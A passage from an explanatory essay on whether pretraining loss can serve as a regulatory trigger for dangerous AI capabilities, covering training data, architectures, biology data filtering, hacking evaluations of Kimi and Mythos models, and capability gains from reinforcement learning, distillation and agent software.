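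### How much the training data matters

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one factor at a time, to find out what shifts these curves. Training data had by far the largest effect. Architecture and tokenizer had little effect, and model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost none. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

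The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 both have an average loss of 3.58 on the reference texts. Their average loss on the correct answers to five sets of questions is 4.04 for FineWeb-Edu and 4.78 for C4, a gap of 0.74. In the same table, switching from Llama to Mamba, a very different architecture, on the same data changes the average by at most 0.18.

However, most of the 0.74 gap comes from MMLU, the test of exam questions, where the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. On the other four tests, their average losses are 4.49 and 4.65, and the C4 model has the lower loss on two of them, HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The MMLU figure also varies a lot between similar models, since a Llama model only an eighth smaller, trained on the same educational pages, has a loss of 3.52. So the data clearly matter, but filtering for educational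 pages seems to help far more with exam questions than with everyday reasoning.

The filtered data also helped more with exam answers than one would expect from the loss on general web text. The two models' losses on RefinedWeb differ by only 0.08. If this pattern holds for larger models, a threshold based on ordinary web text would trigger late for a developer that had carefully selected its data for a particular kind of expertise.

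Code raises a similar difficulty. A web-trained model's progress in predicting English is a poor guide to its progress in predicting code, so a developer that adds a lot of code to its training data could make its model much better at programming with little change in its loss on English prose. Loss on a reference text that included code would reflect some of the improvement, but the regulator would have to decide how much code to include, and any choice would favor some developers over others.

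There is less evidence on synthetic text, which is text a language model has written for use in training. One of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' corpora, the SmolLM Corpus, contains synthetic textbooks and stories, and the values of K furthest from 1 came from pairing it with ProofPile 2, a corpus of mathematical and scientific writing. But the SmolLM Corpus also contains filtered web pages and code, so this result doesn't show that the synthetic text caused the difference. Synthetic text is often more regular than human writing, which makes it easier to predict. A developer that trained on a lot of it could therefore get a low loss on its own data without having a better model. The model might also gain abilities from synthetic text that barely lower its loss on human text.

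Training compute takes no account of the data, so these problems are not a reason to prefer it as a trigger. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each of their six corpora with equal compute. They then measured the error from assuming that each model had the same loss on test answers as the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The average error was 9 percent on HellaSwag, about 11 percent on MMLU and 25 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Loss on a common text reflects at least some of these differences.

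### Architectures with equal loss and unequal scores

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only designs that were already known to compete well. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, covered a wider range, with ten architectures and more than 100 models. They pretrained all of them on C4 for the same number of steps, with the same tokenizer, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a mixture of language tasks. Five of the models ended pretraining with almost the same loss. Their scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, were:

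| Architecture | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 77.1 |
| Switch Transformer | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 75.2 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 58.9 |

The transformer, the standard design for language models, is built around attention, which lets it compare any token with any other. The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the network, and the MLP-Mixer tested here replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing tokens in the part that reads the input. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE often requires a model to compare two parts of its input, such as a question and a passage, which is hard for designs without attention. Predicting missing words in web pages apparently requires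 much less of this comparison. A convolutional model, which mainly combines neighboring tokens, scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, while a standard transformer with the same loss of 1.75 scored 74.0.

The smaller gaps in the table may be partly noise. When Tay and colleagues enlarged another close relative of the transformer, its loss fell from 1.71 to 1.56 but its SuperGLUE score stayed at about 74, then rose to 82.9 at the next size. They also warn that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly.

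Even the proportions of a standard transformer can affect how well its pretraining loss predicts performance after fine-tuning. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of more than 200 configurations, compared a large model with 12 layers and a smaller one with 32. The shallow model had the better pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning it scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE and the deep one scored 79.9. The paper notes that a very large model will still beat a tiny one whatever its shape. The reversals occur between models of similar size, where a threshold would also be difficult to apply.

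Du and colleagues object that such studies measure performance after fine-tuning, whereas their own study prompted language models, which is how most people now use them. This objection is valid for the older experiments but not for more recent work on mixture-of-experts models. These models matter more because several leading developers use them.

### Memorising and reasoning in mixture-of-experts models

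Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have a huge number of parameters but use only a fraction of them, its active parameters, on any one token. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect dense and mixture-of-experts models to learn different things. To memorise n arbitrary examples, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, all of them active. A one-layer mixture-of-experts model of width m needs only about √(nm) active parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million examples and a width of 100, that is about ten thousand active parameters instead of a million. But to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph, a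 one-layer model needs a certain minimum width, however many experts it has.

Experiments showed the same pattern. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised a telephone directory better than a dense model with ten times as many. Adding experts helped little when the task was to find the shortest path through a network of 50 points. Jelassi and colleagues then trained both kinds of model on about 65 billion tokens of real text. At equal loss on held-out text, the mixture-of-experts models were better than the dense models at questions about world knowledge and about equal at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. A model can lower its loss by remembering more facts or by reasoning better, and one cannot tell which from the average loss.

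*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) also found that models with equal pretraining loss can differ in mathematics. The researchers trained families of models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which each token used 2 to 16. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores followed pretraining loss almost regardless of the proportion of experts in use. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, models with equal loss did better if they used more computation per token. When the researchers added experts but kept the number of active parameters constant, pretraining loss kept falling, while performance on GSM8K improved up to a point and then got worse. Judging these models by a loss threshold would therefore put some of them in the wrong order for mathematics.

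After pretraining, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning. Separately, they had each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still lagged. The pattern also appeared on two programming tests, in models trained mostly on Python code.

The two studies disagree about mathematics at equal loss, possibly because of their training data. Jelassi and colleagues trained their mathematical models partly on large sets of worked problems resembling the test questions, and sent every token to exactly two experts. The studies also classify some tests differently, with HellaSwag counted as reasoning in one and memorisation in the other. Both find, however, that a model with many little-used experts is stronger on stored knowledge, relative to reasoning, than a dense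 model with the same loss.

Other evidence supports using loss. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a tight relation between pretraining loss and errors on several kinds of prompted task, including world knowledge, regardless of the proportion of experts in use. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of their design, which kept the amount of text fixed and so gave models with more experts less text per parameter. Mathematical performance peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, so the best number of experts might be higher with more text. It is therefore unclear how large the effect would be in a leading developer's model, which trains on far more data.

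State-space models are another alternative to the standard transformer. They read text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, instead of looking back at every earlier token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that one such model, Mamba, followed almost the same curves as Llama when trained on the same data. However, their models had only about 420 million parameters, and the tests were short questions. None of the tests required a model to retrieve a detail from a long document, where a fixed-size summary should be a greater handicap.

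### Training methods and very long training

Models with the same architecture can also have equal loss but differ in how useful they are for other tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. For one language, it was 3.196. They trained two identical 235-million-parameter networks on that language, one normally and one with an added objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal representations to identify grammatical categories. It was right 89.9 percent of the time for the normal network and 83.1 percent for the other. A lookup table of the exact probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, scored only 71.2 percent.

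Larger models also scored 2 to 7 percentage points higher than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues link these results to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They prove that, once a model has reached the lowest possible loss, the randomness in ordinary training pushes it towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, flatter solutions transferred better to other tasks.

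Du and colleagues reply that the theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are far from it. This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to real models, but the experiment with the spoiled network still shows that equal loss does not guarantee equal usefulness, even with the same data and architecture.

Very long training on real text may have the opposite effect from the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. After instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper found that longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to change,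 so later training does more damage to what the model has learned. Pretraining loss can therefore fall while the finished model gets slightly worse. For a safety rule based on loss, this mostly means some false alarms, which are less serious than missing a dangerous model. But such cases could be common, because developers often train small models for a very long time.

### How wide the spread is

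Among standard transformers and their close relatives, models with the same loss on the same data differ by a few points on SuperGLUE, and part of that is noise. Including unusual designs widens the spread to almost 20 points, the largest gap in any of these comparisons. But designs like the MLP-Mixer have not displaced the transformer, partly because they transfer badly. Mixture-of-experts is the architecture that would cause problems for a regulator in practice, especially if the concern is mathematics or programming.

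Training data matter more than architecture in practice, because every developer has its own mixture and few disclose it. Data affect both the loss a model gets on the reference text and the abilities that go with that loss. Even on RefinedWeb, the most neutral reference text in the table, the choice of training corpus changed the loss by 0.08 nats in models of equal size. At Chinchilla's scale, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts the same change from a tenfold increase in compute. On a reference text that resembles one developer's data, the difference can be five or more times as large. These studies did not measure whether such gaps shrink in models as large as today's. Unless these gaps shrink, a single loss threshold for all developers could not reliably separate models that differ tenfold in compute. Loss could still show how far a developer's new model had advanced beyond its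 previous one, provided that the data and design had changed little.

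## What loss says about dangerous capabilities

Du and colleagues plotted benchmarks of ordinary knowledge and reasoning against loss, but safety rules usually concern narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. A regulator who uses loss as the trigger assumes that those abilities grow as loss falls. The best theoretical argument for that assumption comes from a method for forecasting AI.

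### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) describes the Direct Approach, a method from the research group Epoch AI. The method starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's work from that of human experts, the model must be at least as competent as they are, since any weakness would reveal which work was the model's. It then uses loss to calculate how much text a judge would need to tell the two apart.

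A model's loss on human text has two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + g

The entropy is the loss of a perfect predictor. The gap g is the loss that comes from the model's own imperfection, and mathematicians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model. Suppose a judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly and starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a passage. If a person wrote it, each token adds g, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favor of a person. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of 4.61, so

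tokens needed ≈ ln(100) / g

With a gap of 0.1 nats, the judge needs about 46 tokens, or two or three sentences. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the gap doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert gathers evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by some constant factor, set to 50 in the table for illustration. The last column applies Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with compute split optimally between model size and data.

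| Gap (nats per token) | Tokens needed by an ideal judge | Tokens needed by a judge 50 times slower | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Chinchilla) | 19 | 940 | 6 × 10²³ |
| 0.10 | 46 | 2,300 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.023 | 200 | 10,000 | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Ten thousand tokens is roughly the length of a scientific paper. A model in the last row could write papers, including ones on dangerous subjects, that an expert would struggle to tell from human ones. By this argument, the model could also do the thinking behind them.

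### Where the argument fails

The gap measures how fast evidence builds up only when a person wrote the passage. When the model wrote it, the rate depends on an average over the model's own text, which loss on human text does not determine. For example, a model might predict perfectly except that, at one token in a thousand, it writes something no person would write. Its gap would be only 0.001 nats, so the ideal judge would need about 4,600 tokens of human text to be confident that a person wrote it. Given the model's text, the same judge would identify it as the model's after about 1,000 tokens on average.

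Nobody can measure the entropy of human text directly, either. Barnett and Besiroglu took it from the constant E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. In a post introducing the method, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett concedes that even an unlimited model might not reach the true entropy, for instance because it can see only a limited amount of earlier text. Besiroglu's later re-fit raised E from 1.69 to 1.82. Without any change to the model, that cuts Chinchilla's gap from 0.25 to 0.16 nats and raises the ideal judge's requirement from 19 tokens to 30.

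The human factors are much less certain. Epoch staff's guesses, from the 15th to the 85th percentile, were about 10 to 289 for the slowdown factor and about 3,100 to 142,000 for the number of tokens over which a model would have to stay convincing before it could transform the economy. Combining the ends of these ranges gives a required gap of between 0.0003 and 0.43 nats. Chinchilla already meets the loosest of these requirements, but it did not transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could narrow the range, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. Barnett thought the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting, but that the alternatives were probably worse.

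A more basic problem for a safety rule is that the method estimates a level of training by which a model would surely have an ability, whereas a trigger has to fire before the model gains it. The method infers competence from writing that is indistinguishable from a person's, but a model can be competent without writing that way. A Go program, for example, can play better than any person in a style no person would use. No known training run comes near the 10³⁰ operations in the last row of the table, yet models can already exploit most of the software flaws in some tests.

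The argument also concerns all the text people produce, and very little of that is about weapons or hacking. One reader of Barnett's post asked whether average loss could keep falling, as developers added data unrelated to science, without any gain in scientific ability. Average loss could likewise fall without any gain in a dangerous ability, or a dangerous ability could grow without a fall in average loss.

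### Rare subjects in an average

Average loss is a weighted sum over subjects:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where each w is a subject's share of the tokens and each L is the model's loss on that subject. Suppose virology makes up 0.01 percent of the text. If loss on virology falls by a full nat and nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.0001 × 1, or 0.0001 nats.

A fall of one nat in the loss on virology text is large, because it means the model gives the typical correct token 2.7 times as much probability as before. But if virology makes up one ten-thousandth of the text, the average loss falls by only 0.0001 nats. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla would have got the same fall from about 0.3 percent more compute, and nobody would notice so small a change. Under a rule that required new tests whenever average loss fell by 0.05 nats, improvement on virology alone could never trigger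 a test, because the virology loss would have to fall by 500 nats and it starts at only a few.

One defense of average loss is that models seldom improve at virology alone. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, argues that dangerous knowledge comes with general scientific competence, so a system that can reason like a trained chemist will also understand explosives. It predicts that every leading model will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help unless safeguards prevent it. If that is right, average loss doesn't have to reflect virology specifically, as long as it tracks the general competence that virology comes with. This defense depends on how closely dangerous knowledge is tied to general competence, which developers have tested by removing dangerous material from the training data.

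### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers with possible military or terrorist uses. The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. Most of that text was probably harmless, since the team preferred to remove too much than too little.

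O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The unfiltered model got about half of the questions right, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the team relied on two harder subsets. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, the team gave the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second subset, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

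All the models used the same training compute, about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so a compute threshold would treat them alike. A threshold based on loss on ordinary prose would probably do the same, because the models' general scores were so similar. At worst, this would trigger unnecessary safety measures for the filtered models. It is more worrying that a developer could add specialised biology text to its data and get a more dangerous model with almost no change in average loss.

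Filtering does not always separate the two cleanly. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology text in the training data of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores and no such reduction. OpenAI expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but found that gpt-oss's biology results were "not off trend". Reducing the text on a subject is a weaker step than removing it all. gpt-oss is also a much stronger reasoner than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may make up for missing facts in ways they cannot. The WMDP-Bio questions test factual recall more than the ability to carry out a project. The evidence that filtering separates the two is therefore strongest for knowledge and for small models.

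Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next token. It learned from about 9 trillion letters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The model had a high loss on those sequences. Its predictions also did not correlate with how well altered proteins from human viruses work, although for bacterial and human proteins they were about as good as those of leading specialised models.

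In this case, Evo 2 had poor loss on the relevant sequences and also did poorly at a related task. Its average loss over its own data could not have revealed the weakness, because that data contained none of the excluded viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes that the make-up of a dataset shapes what a model can do, and warns that outsiders cannot easily judge a model trained on data they cannot see. A regulator who knew only Evo 2's average loss would have the same difficulty.

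### Hacking ability in Kimi and Mythos

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

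Both sides of the argument about general measures can use these numbers. The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model was still 48 points better than K3, so about five sixths of the improvement remained. Most of the hacking ability apparently came with general skill at programming and long tasks. That favors a general measure, because one that detected the broader improvement would also have given warning of the hacking. But the cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, while Moonshot kept the general programming tasks in the training. Two versions with similar general ability can therefore differ noticeably in how dangerous they are.

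Pretraining loss is an especially poor measure here. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot made the cuts in two stages after initial pretraining: mid-training, in which a model keeps predicting text, but from a more carefully selected mixture; and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3. If so, loss measured at the end of initial pretraining would be identical for a model that solves a third of the tasks and one that solves nine tenths. Loss measured after mid-training might reflect some of the difference, but not the part that came from reinforcement learning.

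K3 had already shown that strong general results need not bring equal skill at hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. But CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that it scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This is stronger evidence against relying on popular benchmarks than against relying on loss, because K3 also lagged far behind in mathematics, so its benchmark scores may have overstated its general ability.

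Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. The model's hacking ability raises the question of whether dangerous capabilities can jump suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and the advance was clear on those.

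The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level, but those organisations were spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. So even within hacking, two closely related skills may have advanced at different speeds.

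A model can be seven months ahead of a trend over time without being ahead of a trend in loss. The commentary *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. If so, loss would also have fallen early, and a trigger based on it would have fired early. If hacking ability instead jumped more than the fall in loss would predict, the trigger would have fired late. Epoch AI's index cannot show which happened because it tracks ability by date.

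### Loss on hacking or biology text

The obvious remedy for dilution is to measure loss only on text about the danger. A regulator could assemble a fixed collection of security research or virology papers and require developers to report their models' loss on it in bits per byte. A one-nat improvement in virology would then appear as one nat instead of 0.0001. Developers could measure this at every checkpoint, as they do ordinary loss, without having the model perform a task. Evo 2 shows that such a measure can detect missing training data, and Patel and colleagues' forecasts show that loss on the right expert text can predict ordinary skills better than loss on web text does.

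Averaging loss can also hide a dangerous capability within a single subject. In a 1,000-token account of how to exploit a software flaw, ten tokens might carry the decisive step. If a model raises the probability of each of those ten from 0.1 to 0.9, its chance of getting them all right rises from one in ten billion to about one in three, but its loss on the document falls by only 0.022 nats. A second model that learns nothing about the flaw but raises the probability of 200 routine tokens from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers its loss by 0.036 nats, so it looks like the bigger advance. Giving more weight to the decisive tokens would help, but experts would have to mark them, and the weighted loss could still miss a model that knows a different route to the same result.

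A model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about biology they had never learned. A high loss on biology text would therefore be weak evidence that a model connected to a search engine is safe. O'Brien and colleagues note that the extra danger may be limited, because a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. This argument is weaker if the work requires combining many passages, which a strong model could do faster than a person.

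Measuring loss on a chosen collection of text also has problems. The most relevant documents may be too dangerous to give to every developer, so WMDP-Bio uses harmless material from neighbouring subjects, and loss on that material is a less direct measure of dangerous capability. A model built to help design vaccines would probably also have low loss on virology text. And developers would have no suitable collection for a capability that nobody foresaw.

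To choose a threshold, a regulator would need a curve like Du and colleagues', but with pretraining loss plotted against a dangerous ability instead of exam questions. Neither the filtering experiments nor the hacking evaluations provide one for language models. The closest evidence concerns genome models, and it is discouraging. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that better prediction of viral sequences did not bring an equal improvement in every related ability. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, warn that a model with higher loss could even be more dangerous than one with lower loss.

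Without that curve, a regulator could still compare a developer's new model with its previous one. Suppose loss on general text has fallen by 0.02 nats and loss on security text by 0.30. The data has probably changed in a way that the average loss does not show, and the developer has good reason to repeat its hacking evaluations at once. If both losses had fallen by 0.02 nats, the developer still could not safely skip the evaluations, because hacking ability can grow with general skill, as most of K3.1 Pro's seems to have done.

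## Capability gained after pretraining

Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently gained much of its hacking ability after pretraining, when its pretraining loss was already final. Large gains of this kind are now common. As Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, current models get many of their most important abilities, such as long reasoning and acting as agents, from training after pretraining.

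The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the clearest case in January 2025. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active on each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND approximation, counting active parameters, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then built several finished models on this base and compared them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The scores are percentages:

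| | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining | None | Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only | Several rounds of both |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

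All four models have the same pretraining loss, so a trigger based on it would treat them alike.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a small, carefully chosen set of requests with good responses. V3 scored 27 points higher than the base model on following format instructions but only 1.4 points higher on MMLU, which suggests that instruction tuning mainly makes existing knowledge easier to use. V3 also went through some reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the gain.

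This stage adds little to total training compute. For R1, DeepSeek made two or three passes through about 805,000 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion tokens. That comes to 2 to 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute for pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning replaces example answers with a score. For each question, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers, and a program checked the final result against the known solution or ran the code on test cases. The training then made successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely, in proportion to an "advantage":

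A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the score of one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are over the 16. If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without instruction tuning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Some commentary, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives an earlier figure of 71.0 percent. The model's answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became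 five to seven times as common as it learned to check its own work.

The training took about 100,000 hours of chip time, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining. This would count as a tiny increase under a threshold on total training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that adding the same share of compute to the pretraining of a model like Chinchilla would have lowered its loss by only about 0.001 nats.

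The rise from 15.6 percent probably overstates what the model learned about mathematics, because base models often fail to present an answer properly. V3 is a fairer comparison because it had ordinary post-training. It scored 39.2 percent, and R1-Zero scored almost twice as much. Leaked contest problems probably don't explain most of the gain, since R1 also solved 75 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, which appeared after its training.

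### Why text-prediction loss can get worse

A regulator would not solve the problem by asking developers to measure text-prediction loss again after reinforcement learning, because this training rewards answers that work, whether or not a person would have written them. As the model concentrates on a few successful ways of answering, it assigns less probability to the many other things people write.

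Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that, in 16 answers to a mathematics problem, their base model used 15.6 different openings on average, whereas the version trained with reinforcement learning used 3.2 and consistently began with "Alright". Suppose that people begin their solutions with one of ten words, all equally common. A model that gives each word a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.30 nats on the first word. If reinforcement learning moves 91 percent of the probability to one word and leaves 1 percent for each of the others, the loss rises to 4.15 nats, even if the model's answers are much better.

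Developers often limit this drift with a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek used a small penalty and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so drift could build up from one reference to the next. The effect on loss may differ between kinds of text. For example, training on mathematics might lower loss on worked solutions while raising it on novels. A higher loss after reinforcement learning would not be evidence that a model had become less capable.

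### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1 to train six smaller models built by other companies. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. A base model of the same size and family scored only 47.0 percent after DeepSeek put it through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent.

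Distilling the 32-billion-parameter student took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations. Most of the computation behind its new ability went into training the teacher, and neither the student's pretraining loss nor its compute total reflects that. A loss threshold based on ordinary models could therefore miss a small model distilled from a dangerous one.

### Tools and agent software

A model can also gain abilities without any change to its parameters. Agent software runs a model in a loop, lets it use tools such as a search engine or a compiler, and stores notes for later steps. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), this can turn a model with modest abilities of its own into a powerful agent whose capability lies as much in the software as in the model. In a simple example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions correctly with the help of a supplied passage.

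Better agent software can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss or training compute. The developer may not know about the software, because customers build their own. Capability evaluations can also miss the gain if testers use weaker software than later users do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make audit findings misleading within days or weeks.

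### More computation per answer

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. R1 used under 7,000 tokens on simple problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and performance rose sharply.

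Taking the most common of many answers raised R1's score on AIME 2024 from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. Doing the same with 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Extra computation therefore helps much more if earlier training has taught the model to use it, and a regulator cannot work out its effect from the amount alone.

At two operations per active parameter per token, a typical R1 answer takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Generating 64 such answers takes only about a hundred-millionth of the compute used for pretraining. The user can choose to use this extra compute months after the developer has reported the training total, and pretraining loss cannot reflect it.

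### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Defenders of a loss trigger can reply that reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do. If so, the base model limits what later training can achieve, and developers could still detect danger with a good measure of the base model. This is plausible because a model trained this way learns from its correct answers, so it must first produce some. DeepSeek says its base model had seen so much mathematics and code that it could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

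Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the idea with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 1 percent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one on 60 percent of attempts and never solves the other. This raises its average single-attempt success rate from 1 to 30 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model would solve 92 percent of such problems on average, and the trained model only 50 percent.

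Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts.

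Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers about as much probability as the more likely of its own answers. This supports the view that the base model was already capable of the reasoning, but the comparison covered only two contest problems. They left open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts over many steps, would produce abilities the base model lacks.

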